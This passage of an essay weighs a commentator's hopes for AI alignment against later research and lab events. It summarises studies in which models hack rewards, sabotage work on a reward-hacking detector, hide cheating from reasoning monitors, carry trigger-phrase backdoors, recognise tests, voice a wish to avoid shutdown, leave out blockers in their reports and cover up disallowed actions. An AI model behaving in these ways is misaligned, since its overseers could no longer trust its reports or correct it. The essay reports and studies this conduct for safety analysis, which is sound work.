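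Another reader asked why Hatfield-Dodds expected extinction to take decades after AI had disempowered everyone. He replied that he couldn't rule out slow or strange scenarios, such as an AI destroying industrial civilization but leaving the survivors alive, and that very fast disasters were plausible too.

### Evidence from his own paper

The next objection drew on a paper that Hatfield-Dodds had helped to write, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published by Ethan Perez and colleagues in December 2022. The researchers had language models write the questions for testing other models, which is much faster than paying people to write them. For many behaviours, one model wrote statements that someone with a given trait would or wouldn't agree with, and a second model filtered out the poor ones. The researchers then asked the tested models whether they would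 make each statement, and compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF.

They produced 154 sets of questions this way. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90–100% of the labels. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back. On questions about philosophy and about language research, the answers of the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Larger models also expressed more desire to acquire resources and protect their goals, and RLHF increased models' expressed desire to avoid being shut down.

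The commenter quoted a summary by Hubinger, another of the paper's authors, which listed several tendencies that he and others had proposed as prerequisites for deceptive alignment, including a model's awareness of being a language model and a willingness to give up short-term gains for long-term ones. Most of them increased with model size and with RLHF. The preference model often favored these answers even more strongly than the assistant did, which suggested that more RLHF would make the assistant worse. The commenter thought no alignment plan could handle this.

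Hatfield-Dodds accepted the findings and agreed that, with current techniques, larger models were on balance showing more worrying behaviour. But he thought Hubinger's summary was a little misleading, because it described models as pursuing these goals when the paper had measured only what they said. He argued that models' stated desires and their actions were less closely connected than people's. His example was SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into, say, a website's search box. A model could explain in detail how to prevent it and then write code that was vulnerable to it. He granted that step-by-step reasoning could lead a model to act on what it said, but he was confident that people could supervise the steps.

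This is a good reason not to treat the questionnaire answers as plans. It also weakens some of the evidence on his own side. If a model's worrying statements are weak evidence of what it will do, so are its reassuring ones, and most of the early evidence for helpful and harmless models came from conversations.

Hatfield-Dodds then asked which safety assumption the commenter expected to fail. The commenter said it was the assumption that deceptive alignment won't happen, and that many people's hopes rested on it. Hatfield-Dodds didn't reply. He had not made that assumption in the essay, where he called a treacherous turn a real concern. He hoped interpretability could help rule it out, but doubted that interpretability would be ready in time.

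### What else he conceded

Hatfield-Dodds voiced the doubt about interpretability, with its range of 0 to 40%, when a reader asked what truths he had left out. In the same answer he said he found a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible, and called that awful. He also mentioned short timelines and society's general inadequacy, but had given up on being precise about them.

He added that if nobody tried to align AI at all, his own estimate of P(doom) might be about 0.8, though he hadn't thought hard about it. This is the closest he came to a personal figure. Since people are trying, his actual estimate should have been below 0.8, unless their efforts make things worse. So 0.95, the top of his range, was an estimate he could respect in someone else but probably not his own.

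Another commenter objected to Hatfield-Dodds's hope for trust between labs and governments, arguing that governments are not monolithic. A lab may be on good terms with one part of a government and at odds with another, they wrote, and many parts can block a decision that none of them can force through. Hatfield-Dodds didn't answer. The objection does little to weaken his claim that well-informed officials are a good thing, but it complicates his moratorium, because one agency might welcome an agreement between labs to stop work while another took them to court over it.

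Other critics thought Hatfield-Dodds was too gloomy. One found even this case for hope "pretty pessimistic", and another thought a massive solar flare was a more sensible worry than evil AI. He recommended several books to the second critic, offered to buy them one, and suggested that they were missing some standard ideas, including that an AI can be highly intelligent whatever its goals.

### Between the pessimists and the optimists

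Some well-known researchers were more hopeful. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out his reasons in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on his blog, Cold Takes. He compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. The child might limit what the manager is allowed to know or do, or have the candidates criticize one another and check only the basic facts. In AI, this would mean building limited systems and using some AIs to check others, much as Hatfield-Dodds hoped to use scalable supervision. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky disagreed directly with Yudkowsky and said he thought there was a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field hardly grew from then on.

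Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, published an essay in December 2022 on why he was optimistic about his team's approach. Like Hatfield-Dodds, he favored a modest first goal, which for him was to build an AI just good enough to help with alignment research. Yet in 2023 he put the probability of doom between 10% and 90%, a range as wide as Hatfield-Dodds's.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, answered *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn little about it from earlier experiments and failures. In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a figure that includes disasters other than a takeover. The 22% is closer to what Hatfield-Dodds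 meant by doom, and it falls near the bottom of his range.

His range also includes most of the pessimists' estimates. Soares wrote of "a very large chance of AGI killing us", and Hatfield-Dodds recalled that Soares's central estimate was substantially higher than his own. But Hatfield-Dodds found 90% credible himself, so he was arguing that nobody knew enough to be sure of the danger, not that it was small.

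Much of that uncertainty is about the sharp left turn. Suppose, for illustration, that doom is 95% likely if the turn happens and 15% likely if it doesn't. Someone who gives the turn a 90% chance will put P(doom) at 87%, while someone who gives it a 30% chance will put P(doom) at 39%. Soares thought he had good enough reasons to predict the turn. Hatfield-Dodds didn't expect it, but he wasn't confident enough to rule out the higher figure.

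## Evidence since 2023 on the points in dispute

In January 2023 both sides were arguing about AI systems that did not yet exist. Developers have since built systems much more capable than those available then. In prerelease testing, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both names refer to the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users.

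### Alignment has generalized less reliably than Hatfield-Dodds hoped

No sharp left turn has visibly happened. Soares wrote that he might change his mind if AIs passed some threshold of capability without one, and a model that solves open problems in physics is far beyond anything he could examine in 2022. This favours Hatfield-Dodds, but not decisively, because Soares could still say that the threshold is higher.

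Hatfield-Dodds also said that, in his experience, helpfulness and harmlessness carried over to new domains at least as well as capabilities did. Two experiments from 2025 are evidence against this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

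Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model seems to have generalized from the apparent bad intent rather than the code itself. That is partly good news, since a model that links many kinds of bad behaviour may also link many kinds of good behaviour. But a small amount of narrow training was enough to make a model behave badly after its developers had already aligned it. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It behaved well without the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed it.

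In the second experiment, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. For example, it might make a program exit early in a way that the grading software counts as a pass. The team gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding exercises from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to them. Nobody at Anthropic had to supply malicious examples. Once the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on every measure of misalignment, although the team had trained it only on coding. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

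The team then applied ordinary RLHF. The model behaved well in conversations but stayed misaligned in many agentic tasks, where it acts by itself over many steps. Pessimists had described this sort of failure, in which a model's skills carry over to new work but the correction doesn't. The team also found a simple remedy. When they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it cheated just as often, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Hatfield-Dodds had expected that researchers, unlike evolution, would be able to make this kind of correction.

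In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, acknowledged that Claude and other AI systems had directed exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic kept its estimate at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

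In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These results don't show alignment collapsing as capabilities grow, but they are also far from showing that AI will never cause a catastrophe.

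### Outcome-based training became standard

Hatfield-Dodds hoped developers could limit or avoid rewarding models for results alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which explained how to make models reason much better by rewarding them for results alone.

DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a single correct number or programs that have to pass a set of tests. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, each with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek scored an attempt mainly on whether the answer was right, plus a small reward for laying it out in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

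advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, including those in the reasoning, which nobody checks for soundness. With this training alone, the experimental version R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

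DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps and given up. Its researchers found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that using a model trained to judge them encouraged reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues had paid people to label the steps of primary-school mathematics, which was a much smaller job than labelling thousands of tokens of reasoning about a competition problem.

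Other leading developers also train reasoning models on checkable results, so this hope has mostly failed. Hatfield-Dodds suggested that process-based methods might produce better capabilities where feedback is scarce. That suggestion is still open, because feedback is plentiful in mathematics and programming. But the reward hacking that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied comes directly from scoring results.

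Developers did get one unplanned benefit from reasoning models, which write their working in ordinary language that people or other models can read. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) by having GPT-4o look for cheating by a stronger model on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. When the team penalized the stronger model for reasoning that GPT-4o flagged, the stronger model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Hatfield-Dodds had warned developers never to train against their interpretability tools for fear of this result.

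The benefit may not last, because outcome-based training doesn't reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1, which slightly reduced performance. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers depend more on being able to look inside the model.

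### Interpretability is useful but not yet a safeguard

Developers now use interpretability to check models before release. While auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns that represented the thought of being tested. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Reading the model's answers could not have provided that evidence. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations and tasks. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model's internal activity connected a hidden state, such as awareness of a test, to something the model did.

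In 2023, polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, looked like a serious obstacle. Many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the overlapping concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to understand than this shift suggests. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the information passing through the model. Shone and Dunlap studied what the neuron adds, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. They checked their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

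One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, so it has one function even though the topics are unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

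This is a better position than the one Hatfield-Dodds had conceded. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But understanding each neuron is different from understanding what a model is doing, because so many neurons are active together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that one model barely got worse at prediction when they kept only its most active neurons for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token. The largest, which at 27 billion parameters is still modest by current standards, needed about 286,000.

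The results for practical safety work are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However, neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

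Two of the leading teams have meanwhile scaled back their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could make measurable progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to understand models fully over the long term to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Nobody can yet rule out deceptive alignment by examining a model's internal workings. Hatfield-Dodds's more modest hope, that interpretability would provide an independent check on other methods, has largely come true. His range of 0 to 40% for having good enough tools in time still looks reasonable, though recent results make the low end harder to defend.

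### AI can do alignment research that someone else has defined

Hatfield-Dodds hoped that an imperfect AI could speed up alignment research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a direct test of this, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers on ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

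This is strong evidence for his view, within limits reflected in the title. Somebody had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try another. The pessimists worry most about failures that nobody has measured, including ones that a model is concealing.

Work on those problems requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this the same month by asking models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while the estimate for humans was 77%. Guessing would get 46 pairs right on average, and often five more or fewer, so the best model's score of about 55 was only just distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near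 chance, and one scored below it.

A model's good results on measured failures also don't show that its motives are good. A misaligned model could do damage in this job without overpowering anyone, by quietly spoiling an experiment on its successor's alignment. For some experiments, reversing a sign in the code might be enough. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the 12% sabotage rate in an experimental model, but the task was very close to this one. For now, people can use AI to speed up the parts of alignment research that they know how to check, which is less than Hatfield-Dodds hoped for but more than Yudkowsky expected to matter.

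### Tests have become harder to trust

To stop in time, developers need reliable tests. A model that can recognize a test may behave well only during it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it has grown along with capabilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, reported more signs of evaluation awareness than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

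Anthropic has the same problem. Its white-box audit of Mythos 5.2 gave 43% of transcripts a score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Scores that high are supposed to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The LessWrong user cheema objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the awareness made the model more careful, the audit overstated how well the model would behave in ordinary use, and readers can't tell by how much.

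Developers must also decide what result would make them stop. In Anthropic's biology trial of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the work participants did with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that this was below the company's threshold for the most serious biological risk, but asked what number would have crossed it. He disagreed with a separate decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Days earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

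Hatfield-Dodds's rule was to stop unless there was a strong positive case for safety. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections required at each level of dangerous capability. The policy implied that the company would pause training if its protections were inadequate for its models' capabilities, though the company could always revise the policy. Version 3, in February 2026, moved away from the commitment to pause unilaterally.

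The employee who led the revision defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the employee's view, the old policy had worked well in one respect, by getting many parts of the company to cooperate on making models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). But its next levels seemed to require defending models against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, potentially for years, and thought it a mistake for a responsible company to stop while others carried on.

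The employee also described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could not show convincingly that its model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under Hatfield-Dodds's rule, a developer in the grey zone should stop. The employee feared that outsiders would think a company that stopped was crying wolf.

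This is also a problem for his prediction of a moratorium, which depended on a major lab seeing something that "really scared" it. If it stays unclear for a long time whether models have dangerous capabilities, there may be no single finding that frightens everyone at once.

### Two labs have paused, separately

OpenAI came closest to the situation Hatfield-Dodds had in mind. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed with no live internet access during frontier training and with a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The eleven-day pause supports his claim that developers can notice trouble and stop.

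Anthropic's halt was longer and had a different cause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. So Anthropic was still willing to slow down on its own nine months after it dropped its commitment to do so. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

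No other lab is known to have joined Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's pause, which is mild evidence against Hatfield-Dodds's prediction. The delay hardly tests the prediction, since by Amodei's account nothing had scared Anthropic. The pause is a better test, but OpenAI treated the incident as a containment fault it could repair in under two weeks, and rivals had little reason to read it as a warning about their own models.
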